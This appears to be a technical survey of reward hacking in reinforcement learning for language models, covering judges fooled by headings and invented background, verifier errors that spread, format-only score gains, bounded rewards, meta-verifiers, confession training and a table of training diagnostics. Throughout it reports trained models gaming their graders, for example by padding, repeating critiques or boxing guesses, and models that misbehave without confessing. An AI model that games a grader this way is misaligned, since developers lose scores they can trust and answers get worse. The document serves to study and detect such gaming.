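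The judge made its mistakes consistently. When it graded the same responses five times, it accepted between 32 and 34 per cent each time, and at least 95 per cent of responses got the same grade in all five gradings. The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 59 per cent of its responses had third-level headings, compared with at most 22 per cent in any other run. A "Key context" section of invented background appeared in 55 per cent of its responses, compared with at most 13 per cent in any other run.

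To test whether the style was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add structure to existing responses without changing their answers, then had the original judge grade the results. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 as the rewriter.

| Percentage accepted | Original | GPT-4o rewrite | GPT-5 rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, before training | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| SimpleQA, after training | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
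| HotpotQA, before training | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| HotpotQA, after training | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

The untrained model gained 7 to 15 points when a stronger model changed the layout of its responses. Some of that gain may be real, since the stronger model may also have corrected answers, and the post doesn't report how many rewritten responses contained the reference. The invented background also changed the content, not just the layout. The judge was clearly fooled, but the test doesn't show how much the headings contributed.

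Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line instruction to check whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has seen no reward hacking since. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only one run in 16 went wrong under the old prompt. At that rate, 16 further runs would all be clean 36 per cent of the time by chance, and it would take 47 clean runs to bring this below 5 per cent. The post describes the number of runs since the change only as "many more".

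### Why accepted errors spread

If a grader gives some wrong answers the same reward as right ones, training can favour either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a small task to show how training can come to favour the wrong answers. The model receives six digits, each 1 or 2, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, the input 112212 becomes 21 21 12 12 21 12. The grader is a simple rule that checks only the last pair. Every prompt also contains a hint whose last pair is right and whose first ten digits contain at least one error, so a model that copies the hint gets full reward for a wrong answer.

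Qwen2-0.5B was first trained to solve the task and to copy the hint. A final round of fine-tuning used a mix of 30 per cent correct solutions, 30 per cent copied hints and 40 per cent answers with a wrong last digit. GRPO then ran for 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight responses per prompt. On test prompts, the share of responses that the grader accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. These figures are averages over five runs, and acceptance rose and correctness fell in every run.

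Let p be the share of responses that the grader accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong, so correctness is p(1 − q). At the start, p was 69.5 per cent and q was 56.2 per cent. From there, raising p by one percentage point adds 0.44 points to correctness if q stays the same, and raising q by one point subtracts 0.70 if p stays the same. Correctness therefore falls if q grows more than about 0.63 times as fast as p.

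Moya and colleagues also derive when q grows, for an idealized version of training with very small, exact updates. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average directions in which the model's weights would have to move to make correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely. The share of errors grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. The second is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so errors that are already common get more reinforcement. In a simulation, acceptance and correctness rose together when q started at 10 per cent. Correctness rose and then fell when q started at 30 per cent, and fell throughout when q started at 50 per cent.

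The language model experiment provides little evidence about how often a policy discovers an exploit by itself, because fine-tuning had taught the policy this one and every prompt made it available again. It does show how quickly a known exploit can take over, since each run sampled only 320 responses.

Moya and colleagues prove that no program can reliably detect accepted errors from the training record alone, because the record would be identical if every accepted response were correct. The proof assumes that the record contains no information about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts. A person who knows the task adds such information by reading the responses.

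They added it through audits, which revealed whether an accepted response was correct. After each GRPO update, they adjusted the weights to make the audited errors less likely while trying to keep total acceptance unchanged. Correctness reached 97.2 per cent when they audited every accepted response and 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter, which took about 72 labels per run. A simpler correction that did not try to preserve acceptance ended slightly higher in both cases, at 98.4 and 96.1 per cent, but improved more slowly at first. The labels seem to matter more than the method of applying them. In this task the labels were free of error, which labels for essays or proofs would not be.

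### Hiding style from the grader

If style affects the grader's scores, one defence is to show the grader less of the response. When a task has a short answer, the software can send the grader only the text between the answer tags, so headings or invented context outside the tags can't affect the score. For longer responses, another model would have to rewrite them all in one style before grading.

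The rewriting test above suggests this would reduce an exploiting policy's advantage but not remove it. Before rewriting, the exploiting policy led the untrained model by 26 points on SimpleQA. The lead was still 24 points after GPT-4o rewrote both sets of responses, and 10 points after GPT-5 did. On HotpotQA, it fell from 27 points to 15 with GPT-4o and 9 with GPT-5. Some of the lead may have remained because the rewriters kept the invented background. Both rewriters added structure, so the test doesn't show what would happen if they removed it. Rewriting also requires another model call for each rollout, although the software can skip responses that don't parse.

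Developers can instead try to remove the preference for style from the reward model. ODIN trains a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one meant to track quality regardless of length, and uses only the second during reinforcement learning. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested ODIN with PPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The policy's responses became four times as long as the starting model's, and a separate judge preferred none of them. The test covered only one model and one dataset, but it shows that a quality score designed to ignore length can still reward it.

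### Comparing with a reference

A grader that has a reference doesn't have to rely only on its own impression. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how much this helps when the text being graded is a critique. They were training models to compare two responses, criticise them and choose the better one. With only two options, a correct choice is weak evidence that the critique is sound. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26 per cent of the cases where it chose correctly.

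They labelled 49 critiques as sound or flawed and tried two ways of grading them automatically. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73 per cent of the time when it judged the critiques unaided, and 92 per cent when it compared their main points with a human-written critique. The cheaper GPT-5 mini agreed 49 and 86 per cent of the time. Each critique accounts for about two percentage points, so one or two critiques could not explain the gaps of 18 and 37 points.

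The model still exploited the comparison. The first version of the reward used recall, the share of the human critique's points that the model also made. The model learned to list as many criticisms as it could, and its benchmark scores fell. Wang and colleagues therefore switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's. If the human makes two points and the model makes ten, including those two, recall is 1 but precision is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. They gave credit only for an F1 above 0.5, so this response would earn none.

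In longer runs the model began to repeat the same critiques. Its responses became very long and its critique reward rose, but its choices became less accurate. The paper doesn't explain how repetition raised the score, but it could happen if the grader counted each copy as a separate match. Suppose the model makes one point that matches and three that don't, which gives a precision of 0.25, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.33. If it writes the matching point six times, precision rises to 6/9 and F1 to 0.57, enough for full credit. The fix was to instruct the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

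An answer can also agree with a reference document and still be wrong. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document which states that the novel *1984* came out in 1949. A model that answers "1949" when asked when Orwell wrote it agrees with the document but is wrong, since he wrote it in 1948. Ma, Shi and colleagues trained a reward model to judge whether each sentence matches the documents and then reason about whether it is true. Its F1 score for finding incorrect sentences was 0.34, compared with 0.32 for a model trained to judge correctness directly, so the problem remained largely unsolved.

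### Vetoes and caps in rubrics

Rubrics became attractive partly because rules that check only the final answer leave the rest of the response ungraded. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether posts broke the company's policies. When the reward depended only on the final label, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but mainly because shorter explanations contain fewer statements that could be wrong. The team then added rubric, format and length rewards to the accuracy reward.

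A rubric that adds up its criteria can bring back the problem of format-only responses. Imagine one for an assistant that handles refund requests:

- 3 points for the right decision
- 2 points for citing the right clause of the refund policy
- 1 point each for a greeting, an apology, headings, plain language and next steps

A polished reply with the wrong decision and no clause scores 5, the same as a blunt reply with the right decision and the right clause. Capping the five presentation criteria at 1 point in total lowers the polished reply's score to 1. A hard veto instead sets its whole score to 0 because the decision is wrong. The blunt reply still scores 5 under either rule.

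A veto is a content-first gate inside the rubric, and it is only as reliable as the check that triggers it. If the same judge decides both the veto and the presentation points, a reply that wrongly passes the veto can collect the presentation points as well. The veto is safer when a program or an answer key can decide it. Adding vetoes also increases the number of good replies rejected by mistake. If a rubric has ten vetoes, and the grader wrongly applies each one to 5 per cent of good replies, independently of the others, only about 60 per cent of flawless replies pass them all.

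The critique reward that Wang and colleagues used has both features:

- R = −1 if the format is invalid
- R = 0 if the model chooses the wrong response
- R = 1 + λ × (critique score) if it chooses the right one

The critique score is 0 or 1 and λ is at most 1, so a critique can never earn more than the choice itself. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4 per cent over seven test sets with the full method, 62.8 when critiques earned credit regardless of the choice, and 61.6 with no critique credit. (The paper prints 64.8 for the full method, but its seven scores average 63.4.) These differences are small, but the training curves also show critique quality stagnating late in the run when critique credit didn't depend on the choice.

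Instruction following also combines exact checks with judgments of quality. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained models on requests with constraints that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. A response earned a fixed reward if it passed and nothing if it failed. They also tried adding a preference model's score to that reward, but found the results noisier and left it out.

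*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) found that training on such constraints could produce responses that satisfied them but were still poor answers. To counter this, the researchers used a preference model to adjust the reward. If a response satisfied a constraint, a preference score above a threshold raised its reward and a lower score reduced it. A response that satisfied none got no increase from the preference model, so good style couldn't make up for failing to follow the instruction. The paper also introduced IFBench, a benchmark that uses 58 new constraints to test whether models can follow constraints they weren't trained on.

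### Bounding the reward

A reward model's score often has no upper limit, so a policy that finds a flaw can keep raising it. Fu and colleagues propose to compress the score:

r_RL = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score for the response and r_ref is its score for a response from the starting model. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A response that scores 2 points above the reference gets 0.88, one that scores 5 above gets 0.993, and one that scores 10 above gets 0.99995. The policy gains a lot of reward by beating the reference but almost none by moving from 5 points ahead to 10, where a high score is more likely to reflect a flaw in the reward model.

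Each policy was trained with PPO for one pass through the data. A judge then compared its responses with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests, and the win rates were adjusted for length. The policy trained on the raw score won 0.1 per cent of comparisons, and the one trained on the compressed score won 70.8 per cent. Rescaling the score to its observed range gave 67.0 per cent, and averaging the weights of five reward models gave 60.7. In a check on another dataset, two of the researchers read 200 pairs of responses and preferred the policy's in 70.0 and 71.5 per cent of them, close to the judge's 68.5.

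The benefit was smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute most of the gain under PPO to the value network, which predicts very large rewards poorly and which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's normalization may also undo some of the compression. If a group has two responses that score 5 and 10 points above the reference, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and +1 with or without compression. Compression still has an effect in a group of four that score 0, 1, 5 and 10. The last two get advantages of +0.25 and +1.52 with raw scores, and +0.90 and +0.94 with compressed scores.

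Compression can't correct a preference for the wrong response, since it keeps the reward model's ranking. It would not have helped the HotpotQA run, whose judge already gave only 0 or 1. Fu and colleagues report that it barely improved the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main effect was to keep the policy good for longer, so the exact stopping point mattered less.

### Grading the grader

A grader can look accurate while missing most errors. In the data that Ma and colleagues used, 87 per cent of answers were correct, so a grader that approved everything would have been 87 per cent accurate. When they trained their reward model further and rewarded only correct labels, it became worse at finding incorrect sentences. It improved only after they added a reward for catching errors and a penalty for missing them.

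Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, went further and trained a second model to check the first one's reasons. Their aim was a model that writes mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to look up. The first step was a verifier that reads a proof, lists its flaws and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors, and 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward was

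R = R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. R_format is 1 if the response contains both a boxed score and a fixed phrase that introduces the evaluation, and 0 otherwise.

This reward left a gap, because a verifier that correctly scored a bad proof at 0 got full reward even if it had invented the flaws. Experts therefore graded a sample of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier on these grades. It checks whether the flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

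R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores remained as accurate as before. Training had rewarded the verifier for high scores from the meta-verifier, so some of the gain could come from exploiting the meta-verifier's errors. Expert grades of the same analyses would have been stronger evidence of improvement.

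The two models later did most of the labelling. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several analyses, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a flaw. The proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a score of 1 if no analysis found a genuine flaw. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped from the data. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that in spot checks the labels agreed well with expert judgment.

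The finished system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts confirmed its best proofs. This result is good evidence that the graders were sound enough to train on, but it doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed, because every run used it.

A grader also needs checking as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues had human critiques for only part of their data, so they trained a reward model to predict the critique score for the rest. When they kept the reward model fixed, its accuracy declined during the run. It stayed accurate when they updated it at every step on fresh critiques that they could compare with human ones.

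### Rewarding honest self-reports

Shao and colleagues found that their proof writer tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore required it to follow each proof Y with an analysis Z of its own work, and graded both:

R = R_format(Y, Z) · (α · R_Y + β · R_Z)

R_Z = R_score(s′, s) · R_meta(Z)

R_Y is s, the verifier's score for the proof, and s′ is now the score the writer gives its own proof. The weights are α = 0.76 and β = 0.24. The table shows the total when the format is right and the meta-verifier gives the analysis full marks.

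| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer claims 1 | Writer claims 0.5 | Writer claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

An accurate claim earns the most in every row. But a worthless proof with an honest analysis earns 0.24, so a writer that can't judge its own work might earn more by giving up and saying so. Suppose its proofs on a hard problem are right with probability p and otherwise worthless, and it always claims success. It earns p on average, so giving up earns more when p is below 0.24. A writer that can recognise its failures earns at least as much from a serious attempt, so it has no reason to give up.

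Adding the two scores also gives the proof and the analysis the same advantage. When all the proofs in a group fail, rewarding an honest admission of failure therefore also reinforces the failed proof before it.

OpenAI's version of the idea keeps the two rewards separate. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a request and then write a "confession", a report on which instructions it was supposed to follow, whether it followed them, and where it was uncertain. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. The model is therefore not penalized for admitting that it took a shortcut, and it earns no extra reward by taking one just to admit it.

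Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess its misbehaviour, with a judge scoring the confessions, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. Averaged over the tests, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. A confession doesn't prevent the misbehaviour, and a model could still learn to fool the judge. The approach relies on honesty being easier to reward than good answers, since an honest model only has to describe what it did, while a model trying to fool the judge has to invent an account that fits its response.

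## Monitoring a run and testing what the model has learned

Even with a sound grader, a model's score can rise without its answers improving, because the model may only have learned to put the answers it already had where the parser looks for them. Developers can distinguish better formatting from better answers by logging the format and content scores separately during training and by scoring the same saved responses in more than one way.

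### How format alone raises accuracy

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, but a strict parser can read only 40 of those 60 answers. Its measured accuracy is 40 per cent. If training teaches it the format and nothing else, the parser can read all 60 and measured accuracy rises to 60 per cent, although the model solves the same questions.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, split a strict score into two factors:

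accuracy = q × u

Here q is the share of responses in which the parser finds an answer, and u is the share of those answers that are right. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right both before and after training, and the parser can at first read 40 of them. If it can also read two-thirds of the wrong answers, q rises from 0.67 to 1 while u stays at 0.60, so the whole gain comes from q. But u is misleading when format and correctness are related. If the parser could at first read only 5 of the 40 wrong answers, q would start at 0.45 and u at 0.89. Once every answer is readable, u drops to 0.60, and the model seems to have become worse at maths although its ability hasn't changed.

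A second parser avoids this problem. Chang and colleagues scored each response with a strict parser and with a lenient one, which took the last number in the response if the strict parser found nothing. The gain in the strict score equals the gain in the lenient score plus the decrease in the gap between them. In the example, the lenient score stays at 60 and the gap shrinks from 20 to 0, so format accounts for the entire 20-point gain in the strict score.

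Four small instruction-tuned models were trained with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The second row of the table shows results for the same Qwen2.5-1.5B models as the first, but with a reworded prompt.

| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Gain from the smaller gap | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reworded prompt | 54.4 | 74.5 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
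| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | 14.1 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6 | 85.4 | 15.8 | 4.1 |

Rewording the prompt reduced the smallest model's apparent gain from 64 points to 20 but hardly changed its gain under lenient scoring. A developer who saw only the strict scores in the first row might conclude that 100 steps of training had taught the model school maths.

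### Re-scoring trained models

The effect can be just as large on tests outside the training subject. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared four maths-trained models from the *SimpleRL-Zoo* group with the three 7-billion-parameter base models they started from. The trained models scored an average of 22.5 points higher on three multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science when the answers were extracted with parsers copied from public code. The gain on the same responses was only 4.0 points with a parser that accepted an answer either in a box or in plain text, so 82 per cent of the reported gain came from format. The figure was 77 per cent when language models replaced the second parser. The base models tended to write sentences such as "The correct answer is B", whereas the trained models put the B in a box.

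The share varies a lot with the parser and the model. It was 56 per cent for a public parser that also searches the text for letters. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with a different recipe, it was about 2 per cent, because the base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Lyu also wrote the prompts and applied some parsers to tests that their developers don't use them for. The 82 per cent therefore doesn't estimate how much the published results overstate the gains.

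Format can also change which reward seems to work best. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 reward functions and used them to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K. They then combined the most successful ones. With a strict parser, the best combination, of five rewards, scored 66.0 per cent, and a combination of three scored 58.5 per cent.

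A second scoring of the same responses used a parser that searched the whole text for a number when the tags failed. This raised the scores of the five larger combinations trained for the full 500 steps by 1.2 to 2.0 points, and raised the combination of three by 9.2 points to about 67.7 per cent. The combination that had led it by 7.5 points under strict scoring now scored 67.3 per cent. A developer choosing by strict score would have rejected a reward that taught the maths equally well.

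### Training on format alone

Another way to measure the contribution of format is to train without any reward for right answers. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a box containing valid mathematical notation and 0 otherwise. For about 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as fast with this reward as with a reward for right answers, and these steps produced roughly 85 per cent of the total improvement. The format-only run then levelled off. The table shows average scores on three maths tests at the end of training.

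| Starting model | Before training | Format reward only | Right answers rewarded | Share of the gain from format reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra maths training | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
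| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* also adds a reward for responses of moderate length. The version for ICLR 2026 reports that this brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 33.3 per cent on AIME 2024. Earlier drafts reported 40.0 per cent, or two more of the 30 problems, from a run on different training data.

The runs that rewarded right answers did more than improve format. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 87.3 per cent of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's responses were well formed and 61.7 per cent were right. Format-only training raised these figures to 96.3 and 70.1 per cent, and rewarding right answers raised them to 95.0 and 74.0 per cent. If only well-formed responses could count as right, then u, the share of well-formed responses that were right, rose from 71 per cent to 73 per cent with format-only training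 and to 78 per cent when right answers were rewarded. On the same assumption, better format accounts for about 6.4 of the 8.4 points of accuracy gained from format-only training, but only about 5.4 of the 12.3 points gained from rewarding right answers.

Some of the format gain was also useful in itself. Xin and colleagues found that the untrained model often repeated itself, for example by writing one box after another. This largely stopped within 15 steps.

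*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a looser format reward, given to any response with a non-empty box. This reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 13.8 points from 49.4, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. But rewards assigned at random raised it by 21.4 points, so a gain under a format-only reward doesn't show that learning the format caused it.

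The results differed by model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved clearly with the format reward. The two OLMo2 models made significant gains only when training rewarded right answers. In models outside the Qwen family, weak rewards such as the format reward often left accuracy flat or reduced it. Because Qwen models improve under almost any reward, Shao and colleagues recommend testing new rewards on several model families.

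In a small open testbed built on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a format-only reward raised the share of GSM8K responses with answer tags from 0.438 to 1.000 but cut accuracy from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of that drop had occurred by the first check after training began, when accuracy was 0.060. When the reward gave 0.3 for format and 0.7 for a correct answer, the format rate rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. Each result comes from one run and 50 test questions, but the fall in accuracy under the format-only reward is too large and too steady to be measurement noise.

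### Why the same reward helps one model and ruins another

A format reward makes well-formed responses more common, along with any other traits those responses tend to share. Suppose two models each write full working 80 per cent of the time and guess immediately otherwise. Full working leads to a right answer 50 per cent of the time and a guess does so 5 per cent of the time, so both models start at 41 per cent accuracy.

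The first model boxes its answer in 90 per cent of worked solutions and 30 per cent of guesses. Keeping only the well-formed responses for training raises its accuracy to 47 per cent. The second model omits the box or runs out of space in 60 per cent of its worked solutions, but always boxes its guesses. The same selection lowers its accuracy to 33 per cent. If training continues until each model uses only the kind of response that passes the format check more often, the first model's accuracy reaches 50 per cent and the second's falls to 5 per cent.

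Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems to resemble the first model. Shao and colleagues found that it wrote Python code in its reasoning in 65 per cent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, against 28.0 per cent for the others. After training with spurious rewards, such as random ones, the share of answers with code rose to about 90 per cent or more. If the accuracy of each kind of answer stayed the same, a rise from 65 to 90 per cent would add about 8 points to overall accuracy, which is a sizeable part of the 21 points gained with random rewards but less than half.

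The testbed model's result is harder to explain. In another run from the same starting model, 41.7 per cent of responses had the tags and 10.0 per cent had both the tags and the right answer. About 24 per cent of tagged responses were therefore right, close to the model's overall accuracy. Selecting only the tagged responses would have left accuracy almost unchanged, so the format-only reward must have led the model to a kind of response that was rare at first. These responses were most likely tags with little or no working, which would be visible in a log of response lengths.

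Before using a format reward, developers can compare the accuracy of well-formed and malformed responses from the starting model. A large difference suggests which way accuracy will move at first, but a small difference doesn't rule out a collapse, as the testbed shows.

### What to log during training

The training software should log every reward component before applying weights or normalization. The total reward can rise while correctness falls, as it did in the search-agent example, and the separate curves show this immediately. Progress is easier to judge on a fixed set of held-out questions than on the training batches, whose difficulty may change from step to step.

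Average format and content scores still don't show how often a response is both well formed and right. If 80 per cent of responses are well formed and 50 per cent are right, the share that are both could be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent. Using a lenient parser to count the responses in each of the four combinations of format and correctness gives the actual share. The table below shows two runs that start from the same point and reach the same strict score.

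| Outcomes per 100 responses | Neither | Format only | Content only | Both | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Run that learns only format | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Run that learns to solve more questions | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 60 |

The first model still solves 60 questions, but the second now solves 80, 20 of them without the format. Learning the format would raise the second model's strict score by another 20 points.

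Response length often shows a problem before accuracy does. A sudden fall suggests the model has started to guess, and a rise towards the length limit means the software is cutting off more responses. Xin and colleagues reproduced a reward that grew in proportion to length, and by step 54 the model exceeded the limit in 52.9 per cent of its responses. Length alone is ambiguous, because in their other runs it fell for the first 30 steps while accuracy improved. Logging length separately for right and wrong answers makes the cause of a change easier to identify.

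The log should also record the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward, separately for format, content and total reward. It should distinguish groups that are all right from groups that are all wrong. A rise in all-right groups usually means the questions have become too easy, while a rise in all-wrong groups may be the first sign of a collapse.

This measure can also explain why a format score stalls just below 1. In a Hugging Face forum post, *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, a user describes a format score that climbed quickly and then stayed near 0.96, with four rollouts per prompt. If rollouts pass independently, all four pass in 85 per cent of groups at that rate, so few groups still provide a training signal for format. The user suspects that the KL penalty then pulls the model back towards its original style. This is plausible but untested,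 and the remaining failures could also be responses that reached the length limit. Reading a few of the failed responses would show which explanation is more likely.

### Testing saved responses

Most of the evidence about what a model has learned comes from responses that developers can save and re-score later. The starting model and every checkpoint should answer the same held-out questions with the same prompt. Re-scoring the saved responses with a second parser takes minutes on an ordinary computer. Lyu recommends naming the parser behind each result and reporting how often that parser finds an answer in the base model's responses. If the rate is low, much of any later gain may come from learning the format.

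The second parser needs checking too. In the testbed, the three parsers were compared with a language model that identified the final answer in 500 responses. A parser that took the last number recognized 91 per cent of the right answers, and 96 per cent of the answers it accepted were right. One that accepted the right number anywhere in the response found more of the right answers, but 30 per cent of those it accepted were not the response's final answer. The strict tag parser missed 69 per cent of the right answers. In a trial with a Llama model, the score from Lyu's parser fell by 19 points because training had moved answers to places the parser didn't cover. Reading a few dozen responses on which two parsers disagree usually shows which one is wrong.

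If a model judges the content, a second parser may repeat the judge's mistakes. The comparison then needs a grader that was not used in training, such as a different judge, a person, or a search for the reference answer. A search of this kind exposed the jump in judged accuracy on HotpotQA.

Another useful test is to ask for the answer in a different format. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to box its answers, then asked it to put them after four hash marks. Before this training, the model followed the request in 95 per cent of responses. In four of five training runs the rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and almost every failed response used a box instead. In the fifth run it rose by 2.5 points. The accuracy curve for boxed answers would not show the drop, and a developer who did only the fifth run would have missed it.

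Finally, someone should read responses whenever a score jumps, ideally comparing answers to the same questions from the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. If a new trick appears in 10 per cent of responses, a random sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of containing at least one example. The responses with the highest advantages are also worth reading.

Summary statistics are a weaker substitute. One reward that Ahmadi and colleagues tested gave full credit for three or more lines of reasoning, which gave the model an obvious incentive to pad. Right answers averaged 6.5 lines and wrong ones 5.5, and the right ones contained more arithmetic, so the researchers concluded that simple padding was unlikely. But a model could pad both kinds of answer. Comparing the trained model's responses with the untrained model's on the same questions would have been a stronger test.

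### From symptom to remedy

The remedies below are first steps for a GRPO run with one format score and one content score. If accuracy has already collapsed, the failed Lagrangian runs suggest that it is usually better to return to an earlier checkpoint before changing the reward.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy rises but lenient accuracy stays flat | The model has learned only the format | Re-score the starting model's responses with the second parser | Report both scores, and judge progress by the lenient one |
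| Format approaches 100 per cent while accuracy and length fall | The model guesses to collect format credit | Compare lengths and read responses from before and after the fall | Use a content-first gate from an earlier checkpoint |
| Format stays near zero | The check rejects good responses, or the model never produces the format | Run hand-written examples through the check and read 50 rollouts | Fix the check, or teach the format with a prompt or worked examples |
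| Format stalls at about 95 per cent | Responses reach the length limit, or the KL penalty pulls the model back | Read the failures, then try a short run without the KL penalty | Raise the length limit, or use a well-formatted model as the KL reference |
| Accuracy holds steady but format declines | A lenient grader gives the model no reason to keep the format | Count content-only responses at each checkpoint | Add a small format reward for right answers |
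| Most groups have no reward variation | The questions are too easy or too hard, or the responses have become repetitive | Separate all-right from all-wrong groups and compare the responses within them | Change the mix of questions, or return to a more varied checkpoint |
| The training grader's score jumps but an independent grader's does not | The model exploits the training grader | Read responses that only the training grader accepts | Stop the run and repair the grader |
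| Length climbs to the limit and accuracy drops | The reward favours length, or the model has stopped ending its responses | Plot the share of responses cut off at the limit | Remove the credit for length, or penalize only responses that reach the limit |
| The model ignores requests for any other format | Training used only one format | Ask the held-out questions in a second format | Train with several formats and reward the one each prompt requests |
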